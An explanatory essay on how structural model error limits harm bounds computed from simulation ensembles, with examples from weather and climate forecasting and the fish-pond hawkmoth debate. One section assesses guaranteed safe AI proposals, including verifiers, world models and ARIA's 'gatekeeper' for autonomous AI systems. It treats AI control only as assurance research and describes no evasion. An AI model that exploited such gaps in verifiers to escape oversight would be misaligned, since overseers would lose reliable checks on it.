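# Structural model error and bounds on harm computed from simulation ensembles

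## What does a harm bound computed from an ensemble claim?

A simulator is a mathematical model that people run, usually on a computer, to predict outcomes such as how an epidemic will spread or whether a self-driving car will stop in time. Structural model error is a difference between the simulator's equations and the real system's dynamics that no choice of parameter values removes. To estimate how likely a bad outcome is, people can run the simulator many times, count the runs that end badly, and report an upper limit on the probability. That limit accounts only for what varied between the runs, so it doesn't cover errors that every run shares, such as wrong equations.

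An *ensemble* is a collection of simulator runs. The *harm event* is a bad outcome that a person or program can recognise in the record of a run, such as "the car touches a pedestrian within the next hour" or "the river tops the flood wall before April". A *harm bound* is a stated upper limit on the probability of the harm event. The bound is *sound* if, given its stated assumptions, it is never below the real probability, or is below it only with a stated small probability. The bound may fail if those assumptions are false, and the verifier, meaning the person or program that issues the bound, can state assumptions it cannot check, such as "the simulator's equations are correct".

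### Kinds of ensemble

Weather and climate forecasters routinely use ensembles because a single run is of little value when the model and the present state of the atmosphere and ocean are both uncertain. *Addressing model uncertainty in seasonal and annual dynamical ensemble forecasts* (Doblas-Reyes, Weisheimer and colleagues, 2009) compared the main ensemble designs by forecasting the seasons of 1991 to 2001 after the fact.

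The simplest design runs one model from several slightly different starting states. In three of the forecast systems in the comparison, the forecasters made nine starting states by disturbing the sea surface temperatures and the winds that drive the ocean model. A perturbed-parameter ensemble changes the numerical constants inside one model. The UK Met Office ran the standard version of its climate model HadCM3 and eight versions with 29 parameters changed at once. A multi-model ensemble combines models written by different groups. The one in the comparison had five forecast systems from four European institutes, with nine runs each, for a total of 45 runs.

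| Ensemble | What varies between runs | What every run shares |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The initial condition | The parameters and the equations |
| Parameters | Numerical constants, often the initial condition too | The form of the equations |
| Several models | Equations, numerical methods, constants | Whatever all the models have in common |

Of these, only the multi-model ensemble samples structural differences, as Doblas-Reyes and colleagues point out, and it samples only the differences among the available models. Two of the five systems in their comparison were derived from the same model, HadCM3. They also tried a variant that adds random disturbances at every time step to represent processes too small for the model's grid. This widens the range of outcomes but leaves the rest of the equations unchanged.

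The plainest way to get a probability out of any such ensemble is to take the share of runs in which the event occurs.

A probability is also the right thing to ask for when the system is chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. One simple chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Each step also doubles any error. An error of one part in ten billion grows to more than four fifths of the range after 33 steps, so nobody who measured the starting number to that precision can forecast whether step 33 will land above 0.99. Yet for almost every starting number, the sequence averages one step in a hundred above 0.99, and a narrow cluster of starting numbers spreads almost evenly over the range within a few dozen steps.

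A verifier of a chaotic system cannot promise that the trajectory will stay out of a danger zone at a given distant moment, unless the system can never reach that zone. A requirement on the distribution of outcomes, such as "the probability of entering the danger zone within a year is at most one in 100,000", is still meaningful, and the probability can be calculated. To support such a bound, a simulator doesn't have to follow the real trajectory, but it does have to get the probability right.

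### Counting harmless runs

Suppose that a verifier makes N independent runs and none of them ends in harm. Write p for the probability of harm in a single run. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

With 10,000 harmless runs the limit is about 3 in 10,000, and with a million it is about 3 in a million. The 95% describes the procedure. If p were above 3/N, fewer than one batch in twenty would show no harm. A verifier who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6. Small ensembles leave a high limit. With nine harmless runs, the size of each single-model ensemble in the seasonal comparison, it is 28%.

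The formula applies only to runs drawn independently from a fixed distribution of starting states and parameters. Forty-five runs of five models are not 45 independent samples of models, because the nine runs of each model share the same equations.

The same arithmetic applies to test drives on real roads. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) reason that an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. "Probably" here means with about 63% confidence, because a vehicle that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles. These limits apply to the real failure rate as long as road conditions stay the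 same. They mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A million simulated miles without an intervention would give the same limits, but they would apply to the failure rate in the simulator.

### The simulator's probability and the real one

The gap is easy to write down:

p_real = p_sim + Δ.

Here p_sim is the probability of harm that the simulator would show after infinitely many runs, and Δ is the true probability minus p_sim. If Δ is negative, the simulator overestimates the probability of harm and the bound is conservative. The fraction of the N runs that show harm estimates p_sim with a sampling error of about √(p_sim(1 − p_sim)/N), so a hundred times as many runs make the error ten times smaller. Δ does not depend on N, so more runs do not reduce it. *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, by Allen, Kettleborough and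 Stainforth, has an epigraph from Ludwig Wittgenstein about someone who buys several copies of the morning newspaper to make sure that its news is true.

Suppose the probability of harm is one in ten million in a simulator but one in a thousand in reality. Ten thousand runs will almost certainly show no harm, and the verifier will report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The real probability is more than three times higher. If the verifier then does a million runs, they will show no harm nine times out of ten, in which case the bound drops to 3 in a million. This tighter bound is much more misleading, because the real probability is more than 300 times higher.

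If the verifier somehow knew that Δ was at most 0.001, a valid bound on the real probability would be 3/N + 0.001, which is 0.0013 after 10,000 runs and 0.001003 after a million. By 100,000 runs, the sampling term 3/N makes up only about 3% of the bound, and from there on learning more about Δ would help more than running the simulator again. A small error in the equations does not guarantee a small Δ. In a computer experiment with an imaginary fish pond, nearly correct equations produced badly wrong probabilities.

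Harm events are usually rare and extreme. Allen and colleagues warn that a forecasting system with a good record on ordinary storms may be unable even to simulate a once-in-a-century storm, because different physical processes may matter in it. A good record on common events is therefore weak evidence that Δ is small for the event in the bound.

Two faults can contribute to Δ. With *parameter uncertainty*, the equations have the right form and each constant has a correct value that nobody knows exactly. With structural model error, no value makes the model correct. For example, a model of a falling skydiver that leaves out air resistance has one constant, the strength of gravity. A modeller can lower it to match the skydiver's speed at any one moment, but the real speed levels off at roughly 55 metres per second, while the model's speed keeps growing at every setting above zero. Allen and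 colleagues make the same distinction when they divide the systematic errors of climate models into those that come from poorly constrained parameters and those that come from a structure that cannot represent the phenomenon of interest.

An ensemble over parameters only partly deals with the first fault, because its p_sim is an average over the values the verifier chose to sample. Suppose there are a hundred equally weighted values, and harm has a probability of 10% under one of them and never happens under the others. The ensemble's probability of harm is then 0.1%. If the dangerous value is the correct one, the real probability is a hundred times greater. Measurements can reduce this problem by ruling out wrong values until something close to the correct one remains. But when the structure is wrong, the same procedure settles on the value that makes the wrong model best fit the data so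 far, and the skydiver example shows that this model may still predict poorly outside those data.

The distinction can be unclear in practice. Climate models cannot resolve individual clouds, so modellers represent their combined effect with semi-empirical formulas. Some values of a constant in such a formula work better than others, but it is doubtful that any value is correct, because the formula itself is an approximation.

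### Guaranteed safe AI

Harm bounds have become important in AI safety through a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce. The *world model*, a simulator in the sense used here, mathematically describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* mathematically describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* supplies a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". They add that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

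"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 9 is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is at most the value the verifier establishes. The framework defines its guarantees relative to a world model, so "true" here means true in that model, and even a flawless Level 9 proof bounds only p_sim. Such a proof eliminates sampling error but does not reduce Δ.

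To account for structural error, the paper calls for world models that represent both Bayesian uncertainty, to which a modeller can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can justifiably assign any. Its formal definition lets the world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, so a verifier can use a credal set (a set of distributions) when no single distribution is justified. For human behaviour, the paper suggests listing a class of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each of them. It also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a backup if observations contradict the model. The most ambitious world models it describes come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. Such a proof would address structural error directly, but the paper predicts that this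 approach would require immense computation. It also acknowledges that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

They respond to the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic for any sufficiently accurate model. One reply is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. That may be true, but it does not give the verifier such a model. Another reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair argument for having a world model, but it does not help to quantify Δ.

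Their most specific reply is that the verifier can account for model uncertainty, which they illustrate with a small calculation. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model over n steps. Then the system should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is 1,000, the allowance for model error is 0.001, more than three times the bound of 3 in 10,000 that came from ten thousand harmless runs. If ε is one in a thousand and n is unchanged, the guaranteed probability of safety drops to 37%.

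The calculation is correct given ε, but ε is hard to find, and more simulator runs don't reveal it. The phrase "wrong with probability ε per step" suits a model that is usually exact and occasionally fails. If the equations are missing a term, the model is slightly wrong at every step, so ε, read literally, is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A verifier could instead define ε as a distance between the model's transition probabilities and the real ones, but someone would then have to bound that distance.

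The largest public attempt to build tools for this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan depended heavily on world models of physical systems. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system act only with a proof that the system met a specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences. Electricity grids and supply chains were among the candidate applications. Teams of people were to audit the mathematical models, because the proof would assume that the models correctly described what can happen.

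The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and verification and makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications to physical systems, although existing projects there continue to their scheduled completion. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists open rolling funding for cybersecurity, alongside theory teams tasked with representing different sources of uncertainty.

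The move to software makes structural error less pressing, because the rules by which a program runs are far better known than those of a power grid or an epidemic. Some error remains, however. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The programme still lists climate, weather and epidemic models for later work. Ammann writes that the uncertain causal structure in these areas may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A proof that a climate model is consistent would help the people who maintain it, but it would not by itself put an upper bound on the probability of a flood.

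## How wrong can the probabilities of a nearly correct simulator be?

A verifier usually can't calculate Δ, the gap between the simulator's probability and the real one, because nobody knows the real equations. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by inventing the real system, a pond of fast-breeding fish. They wrote one equation for how the fish population really changes and a slightly different one for a forecaster's model, then compared the probabilities they got from each.

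### The fish pond

The state of the pond is a number r between 0 and 1: the number of fish divided by the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model is the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, which gives next week's population as

r_next = 4r(1 − r).

The true rule mixes in a small amount of a fourth-degree polynomial:

r_next = (1 − ε) · 4r(1 − r) + ε · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1.

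The two rules give closer results than their formulas suggest. If L is the model's forecast, 4r(1 − r), the true value is L − 0.02 · L(1 − L). The gap is largest, at 0.005, when L is one half. For example, a pond at 85.3% of capacity drops to about 50.0% in the model and 49.5% in reality. The error is structural because replacing the 4 with another constant cannot turn the model into the true rule.

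Frigg and colleagues picked a true starting population at random and placed 1,024 starting points around it, to represent a forecaster who cannot count the fish exactly. They ran every point under both rules, divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins, and took the share of points in each bin as its probability. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but were almost completely disjoint after eight. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, a companion paper by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, reports that almost all the model's points were then below half capacity and almost all the true ones above it. A verifier who defined harm as "the pond is more than half full in week eight" would have reported a low bound on an event that was nearly certain.

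Chaos alone did not cause this, because the points that followed the true rule gave a good forecast throughout, with the real population staying where they were dense. A more accurate fish count would not have helped either. Even when the model started from the exact population, its trajectory soon bore no relation to the real one.

To check that the first example was not a fluke, they repeated the calculation with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. They measured the disagreement at week eight by relative entropy. For the bin where each model run ended, they divided the model's probability by the true one, then averaged the natural logarithm of this ratio over all the runs. Identical distributions score zero, and a score of 7 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1,100. The maximum is about 10.4, because the calculation gives empty bins a nominal probability of 1 in 32,768 instead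 of zero. The first example scored 8.23. Over the whole set, the model's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half the cases scored 7 or more. Bradley and colleagues summarise the results a little more mildly: a third of the pairs diverged as badly as the first example, a third diverged less, and a third stayed fairly close. A forecaster who has only the model cannot tell which of these groups their own case belongs to.

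### How a tiny error takes over

Suppose the real rule in the number-doubling system from the previous section is to double the number, add 0.001 and drop any whole part, but the simulator leaves out the 0.001. After one step, the simulator's result is off by 0.001. Each later step doubles the existing error and adds another 0.001, so after nine steps the error is 0.511, about half the range. Over the same nine steps, a cluster of starting numbers 0.0002 wide grows to about a tenth of the range. The simulated and real clusters no longer overlap, so the simulator gives a probability of zero to every outcome that can really happen.

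If the cluster instead starts 0.01 wide, the shift stays at about a tenth of the cluster's width because both grow at the same rate, and the simulated probability of any event is wrong by at most about 0.1. The error in the probabilities in this system depends on the size of the error per step relative to the uncertainty about the starting state. Measuring the starting state more precisely therefore helps when the equations are right, but when they are wrong it narrows the ensemble and reduces its overlap with reality. Even an error of 0.1 is far too large for a verifier who wants to certify a probability of one in a million.

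### The casino

At four weeks the fish-pond distributions still look alike. Frigg and colleagues used an imaginary casino to test whether this makes four-week forecasts safe. Players bet on which of the 32 bins the population will be in after four weeks. If the model gives a bin the probability q, the casino pays 1/q pounds for each pound staked on it. When q is correct, these odds are fair and players break even on average.

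Nine players start with £1,000 each. In every round, each player stakes a tenth of their wealth on bins in one band of probability: the first bets on bins with q above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on bins below 1/256. They know only the posted odds. Bradley and colleagues report that such players made no consistently large gains in simulations where the casino used the right equations. When the casino used the logistic map to set the odds, seven of the nine had multiplied their money at least tenfold after 2,500 rounds, and the other two had gone bust. The experimenters then repeated the game from 2,048 starting distributions, each time with a casino that held £1 million. Most of the casinos failed within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

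A pound staked on a bin returns p/q pounds on average, where p is the true probability and q is the model's probability. If q is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 100, the difference is less than 0.01 and would be hard to see on a chart, but the player gets back an average of £100 for every pound staked. A single winning stake of £100 at those odds pays £1 million, the casino's entire capital. The largest losses did come from long odds on events that were in fact likely. The casino is therefore a severe test of small probabilities, but a poor test of whether the model is useful for common events. Small probabilities are what matter for a harm bound. A verifier who reports 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100 underestimates the expected number of disasters by a factor of 100, even though the absolute difference between the probabilities is small.

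Frigg and colleagues tried to keep the casino solvent by shortening the odds. In one scheme, the casino assigns every event at least a minimum probability, whatever the model gives. In the first example, a minimum of 0.05 left two players winning, 0.1 left one, and 0.2 left none. The resulting numbers no longer add up to one, so they are not probabilities, and the paper leaves open how to base decisions on them. The remedy is almost useless for a harm bound, since a verifier who must assign harm a probability of at least 20% cannot certify anything as safe. The experimenters also found the right minimum by playing against the true rule, which a real verifier doesn't have. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith later recommended more broadly that decisions rest on the best estimates of real-world quantities rather than on optimal values inside an imperfect simulation.

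### The hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues conclude from the pond that any nonlinear model with even the slightest structural error may give probabilities too unreliable to base decisions on. (In a nonlinear model, doubling an input need not double the output.) Erica Thompson had named this the *hawkmoth effect* in her 2013 doctoral thesis, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the popular name for chaotic sensitivity to the starting state. Forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect by giving probabilities, but the LSE group (several of its members worked at the London School of Economics) holds that the hawkmoth effect has no comparable remedy. One of the group's targets was UKCP09, official British climate projections detailed enough to include the temperature on the hottest day of 2080 in central London.

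One invented example of a pond cannot establish a general claim, so the group turned to the mathematics of *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories intact. Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin defined this precisely in 1937 for systems with two variables. If the change and its first derivatives are small enough, their definition requires a continuous, reversible deformation that carries the old trajectories onto the new ones and moves every point by less than a chosen distance.

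Mauricio Peixoto proved in 1962 that, on a large class of two-dimensional surfaces, an arbitrarily small change can turn any system into a structurally stable one. But two-dimensional flows cannot be chaotic. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that in higher dimensions some systems have no structurally stable system anywhere near them. Later theorems established exactly which systems are stable, and the conditions are demanding. Frigg and colleagues argue from these results that modellers have no right to assume stability. If the real system is unstable, the same starting states will eventually evolve differently under the true equations and under a nearby model, and the two probability distributions should diverge as well. Frigg and colleagues call this last step a plausibility assumption and know of no rigorous proof of it. They still put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a nonlinear model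 for prediction.

### What the stability theorems imply

The main critics have been Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science then at the University of South Florida, and several co-authors. Their most detailed reply, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018), starts by arguing that lacking structural stability is a much weaker property than chaos. Structural stability requires every sufficiently similar system to have the same pattern of trajectories, so a system can lack it because of just one exception among the nearby systems, and even that exception may differ only slightly. In a chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state leads far away.

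A structurally unstable model can still predict well. A frictionless pendulum swings forever, but with even the slightest friction it eventually stops. This small change completely alters the pattern of its trajectories, so the frictionless system is not structurally stable. Yet if the friction is slight, the frictionless equations predict the next few swings almost perfectly. Nabergall and colleagues give the solar system as an example of a structurally unstable system that astronomers predict extremely well.

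They also deny that Smale's theorem makes instability the normal case. The theorem concerns which systems have stable ones arbitrarily close to them, not how common stable systems are. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number on the number line, yet a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being a fraction. Moreover, the theorems that the LSE group cites apply to reversible maps, and the logistic map is not reversible because populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

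These objections succeed against the argument from structural stability, but they don't show that forecasts from slightly wrong equations are reliable. A small change in the equations can preserve the pattern of trajectories and still ruin the forecasts, as it does in the number-doubling system. Adding 0.001 at each step gives the same system with every number shifted down by 0.001, so a tiny deformation carries the old trajectories onto the new ones, as structural stability requires. But the deformation pairs trajectories that begin at slightly different numbers. A forecaster starts both systems at the same number, and after nine steps their values are about half the range apart.

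In their reply, *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reject the criticisms and restate their thesis. They now claim only that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error places limits in principle on its ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 claim about any nonlinear model with the slightest error. It still depends on structural instability, though, and doesn't specify how soon the limits matter or how large the errors are, which a verifier would need to know.

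### Is the pond typical, and is its error small?

Nabergall and colleagues also criticize the example itself. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to any bounded rule keeps the largest one-step error below any chosen limit. Some rules that are "close" to the logistic map by this measure therefore diverge from it quickly, while others track it indefinitely. The pond example uses one of infinitely many such rules, and they see no reason to think that the errors in climate or weather models resemble the error in that example.

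They add that the largest one-step error is a poor measure of closeness, because two rules can give almost equal values everywhere and still have very different slopes, or peaks in different places. They prove that the terms of a polynomial with large coefficients can nearly cancel out between 0 and 1, and they argue that the pond's extra term is such a polynomial, since it is plainly large when plotted from −2 to 3.

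This is right as a general warning about one-step error, but it applies less to the pond example. A population fraction always stays between 0 and 1, so the size of the term outside that range doesn't affect the forecasts. Within the range, the slopes of the two rules are also close, differing by at most 0.08, at the ends, where the logistic map's slope has magnitude 4. Both rules have a single peak, at r = 0.5, of the same height. In the number-doubling example, the forecasts diverge even though the two slopes are identical. The critics also cite a version of the true rule that the LSE group printed elsewhere, whose largest one-step error is 0.04 rather than the stated 0.005. This is probably a misprint, since correcting the signs of two terms gives the original formula.

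Whether these examples are typical is harder to settle. Both the pond and the doubling system are chaotic, and chaos amplifies an error in the equations much as it amplifies one in the starting state. In a system that damps disturbances, a small error per step stays small. For example, a rule that halves a number and adds 0.001 at each step never gets more than 0.002 away from one that only halves it. Bradley and colleagues answer the objection that the pond is a toy by saying that weather and climate models probably contain worse errors than 0.005, since grid cells in the global models of the time were about 100 kilometres wide, too coarse for a realistic Andes. They concede that there is "no hard and fast argument" for extending the result to such models, and again place the burden of proof on the modellers.

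The two sides disagree less about actual cases than their rhetoric suggests. Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors dominate error growth in weather forecasting. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European forecasting centre's ensemble predicted that the storm would hit the city, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. Uncertainty about the starting state mattered less than the differences between the models. They also mention the ozone hole. A model without the chemical reactions on polar clouds would never have produced it, however many starting states the modellers tried. But they reject a general presumption against nonlinear models and want the evidence examined case by case.

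*Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes a generative model trained to forecast unusual sea levels along a coast a week at a time. The model had skill in forecasting individual variables but failed to capture how their uncertainties were related. This matters for harm events that combine several conditions, such as high water at two ports in the same week. Training on twice as much data as there is in ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, did not eliminate the problem, and the researchers suspect that the form of the model's output distribution is the cause.

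For a verifier, the disputed burden of proof falls on anyone who presents a number as an upper limit on a real probability. That person is asserting that Δ is small enough for the limit to hold, and must support the assertion whether or not most nonlinear models turn out to be reliable. A scientist who uses the same simulator to understand a mechanism does not have to show this.

### Long-run statistics

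Eight weeks is an intermediate horizon for the pond. When Frigg and colleagues continued to weeks 16 and 32, the two distributions became similar again. Both resembled the *natural measure* of the logistic map, which is the share of time a typical trajectory spends in each part of the range over the long run. By then the starting population no longer mattered. A bound on how often the pond is nearly empty over many years might therefore be about right, even though a forecast for week eight is useless. The long-run agreement is exact in the number-doubling example, where a typical sequence spends 1% of its time above 0.99 with or without the extra 0.001.

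This matters for climate science, where most projections concern averages over decades rather than the weather on a given date. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the LSE case as an argument by analogy and look for where the analogy fails. An earlier version of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) summarises one such failure: climate projections are meant to be independent of the starting state and to estimate how averages respond to changes such as rising greenhouse gases. The same version warns that the LSE argument would prove too much. Frigg and colleagues say that they cast no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support. Their critics answer that scientists need models to attribute the observed warming to its causes, and that an argument against all slightly wrong nonlinear models would undermine those models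 too.

The LSE group has two replies on long-run statistics. One is that similar equations need not have similar natural measures. For example, if the 4 in the logistic map is replaced with 3.83, almost every starting population settles into a repeating cycle of three values, at about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. With 3.82, the population wanders irregularly and spends more than one week in ten between 0.6 and 0.8. The two rules differ by at most 0.0025 in a single step, half the error in the fish pond. Suppose that 3.82 is correct, the simulator uses 3.83, and the harm event is a population between 0.6 and 0.8 in week 10,000. A million runs would show no harm, and the verifier would report a bound of 3 in a million on an event with a real probability above 10%. The error here is a wrong constant, but a missing term can cause the same kind of change in a system's behavior.

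The other reply is that a natural measure exists only if the rules stay the same over time. Bradley and colleagues point out that a changing climate has no such measure. The past frequency of an event is then a less reliable guide to its future frequency, and a simulator has to get the response to the change right as well as the averages.

Some claims remain reliable despite model error. Frigg and colleagues note that one can be certain that the fish population will stay between 0 and 1, and that modellers can gain confidence in other broad features of a system through experience. Problems arise with narrow claims, such as the probability that the population will fall in a small range in a particular week. A broad harm event that does not depend on timing is therefore a better candidate for a bound than one tied to a particular week, provided that the long-run behaviour is robust to the simulator's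 possible errors.

### Sensitivity to the errors that might really be there

Dethier (2021) argues in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* that both sides are wrong to focus on whether small changes in the equations grow exponentially. Such growth has no direct bearing on whether a prediction is reliable, which depends on how precise the prediction has to be and how far ahead it extends. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so the chaos doesn't matter for predicting where a planet will be next year. Newton's theory of gravity is structurally wrong about Mercury, but the resulting error after a century is about a fortieth of the apparent width of the Moon. Conversely, a model may have no chaos-like growth and still be too inaccurate from the start.

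Dethier proposes asking instead whether a conclusion is *safe*, meaning that it would have nearly the same support under other assumptions that the evidence leaves reasonably probable. The conclusion that it is freezing outside is safer if a thermometer reads −5°C than if it reads −1°C, because a small fault in the thermometer is less likely to make it false. His example of an unsafe conclusion starts from Kepler's first law, which puts the Sun at one focus of each planet's elliptical orbit and can be used to derive that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Astronomers in the 17th century could barely distinguish such an orbit from an ellipse with the Sun at its centre, which would imply a force that grows in proportion to the distance. The derivation is valid, but it gave the inverse-square law poor support, because a barely detectable change in the orbit reverses the conclusion.

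This avoids the problem of measuring the distance between two equations. An alternative counts as nearby if the evidence has not ruled it out, however different its formula looks. To test a harm bound this way, one replaces the doubtful parts of the simulator with other forms that fit the measurements about equally well, and checks whether the bound still holds. The test would have shown that the fish-pond forecast was unreliable if someone had thought of the quartic rule and the fish counts were too rough to exclude it. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, similarly argue that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about models, though they concede serious limits in climate science. Frigg and colleagues had already objected that nobody can write down the set of all possible models, and that the models people can run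 may not include a correct one.

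## Does adding more models cover the error?

A verifier who doubts one simulator's equations can run several simulators written by different people. If they give very different probabilities of harm, most of them must be wrong, and the differences show roughly how much the choice of equations matters. Climate scientists rely heavily on this method because, unlike weather forecasters, who can check their model every day, they can rarely compare a forecast with what happened. A climate forecast may concern the 2080s, and *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) notes that a climate model's useful life is much shorter than the wait to check such a forecast.

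The main collection of climate models comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes how modelling groups around the world run their models from 1850 to the near present with the same record of greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions and solar output. Because the inputs are the same, two models' results can differ only because of their equations, numerical methods and constants, or because of the chaotic variability that also makes two runs of one model differ.

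Even the coarse climate models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted the rise in global temperature and the faster warming over land. But Simpson and colleagues also list trends that most models get wrong in the same direction. For example, the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific has strengthened, while most simulations show it weakening. If the models' errors were independent, so many models would rarely err in the same direction.

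### Why the models resemble one another

A random sample requires a population and a rule for drawing from it, and climate modellers have neither. CMIP contains the models that groups happened to build, and nobody knows what the population of all possible climate models looks like.

There is no natural rule for sampling even a single constant. Stainforth and colleagues use the example of the speed at which ice falls through clouds. A modeller could equally well use the time the ice stays in the cloud, which is inversely proportional to the speed. Suppose the speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit. If the modeller draws speeds evenly from that range, two thirds of the runs have a speed above 1. If the modeller draws the inverse evenly from the same range, only one third do, even though the physics is the same.

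The models were also not developed independently. Huang, Hammerling and colleagues (2020), in *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5*, note that many of the supposedly different models in the project's fifth round are versions from the same group. Stainforth and colleagues observe that even groups that don't share code read the same journals and learned from the same textbooks. The groups also face the same limits on computing power. In 2007 no group could run a global model for a century on a grid fine enough to resolve clouds. The models then also left out many of the same processes, such as the carbon cycle and much of atmospheric chemistry.

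### The cost of a shared error

The effect of this on an ensemble's apparent accuracy is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose n models forecast the same quantity. Split the error of model i into a part that all the models share and a part of its own:

e_i = c + d_i.

Assume that both parts average zero and that the d_i are independent of one another and of c. If each model's error has variance V and the errors of any two models have correlation r, then c has variance rV and each d_i has variance (1 − r)V.

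When the verifier compares the models with one another, c drops out, because it moves them all by the same amount. The expected sample variance is therefore only

V(1 − r).

Averaging the forecasts shrinks the individual parts but leaves c as it was. The variance of the error of the mean is

V(r + (1 − r)/n).

The usual formula for the standard error divides the sample standard deviation by √n, which here gives about √(V(1 − r)/n). The true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + nr/(1 − r)). With a correlation of 0.5, that factor is √21, or about 4.6, for 20 models and about 10 for 100 models. Adding models makes the usual estimate more misleading, because it keeps falling towards zero while the true standard error never falls below √(rV).

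For 20 models, with V set to 1:

| Correlation r | Usual standard error | Real standard error | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 7.8 |

Twenty models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent models, and adding more at that correlation never raises this number above two.

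Treating models with correlated errors as independent can make a harm bound far too low. Suppose 20 models forecast the crest of a flood, their mean is 4 metres, and the flood wall is 5 metres high. Each model's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5. A verifier who treats the models as independent measurements of the crest calculates a standard error of 0.16 metres from their spread and puts the chance of overtopping at about one in 8 billion. The real chance is about 8%. Huang and colleagues recount that some early methods for combining climate models made this assumption, treating each projection as an independent disturbance of the true climate.

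Using the models' standard deviation without dividing it by √n is more cautious. In the flood example this also gives about 8%, but only because a correlation of 0.5 makes the hidden part of the error as large as the visible part. At a correlation of 0.75 it gives 2%, when the real chance is 13%.

### Inflating the spread

Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, use such correlations to widen the range of a forecast. They treat the models' predictions as samples, with correlation r, from the distribution of possible future temperatures. The sample variance then reflects only a fraction 1 − r of the full variance, so they divide it by 1 − r. For forecasts of UK temperature from 15 models, a correlation of 0.25 widens the range by about 15%, 0.5 widens it by 41%, and 0.75 doubles it.

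Nobody knows which of these correlations to use. Jewson and Hawkins say that they have no real idea what the correlation is and that it might be as high as 0.99, which would make the range ten times as wide. Fifteen models have 105 pairwise correlations, too many to estimate from one forecast each. Assuming that all the correlations are equal doesn't help, because the spread depends only on the product V(1 − r), and a small V with a low correlation can give the same product as a large V with a high one. Jewson and Hawkins admit that they have replaced an arbitrary widening with an arbitrary choice of correlation. The widened range is also still centred on the models' mean, which the shared error has shifted by an unknown amount.

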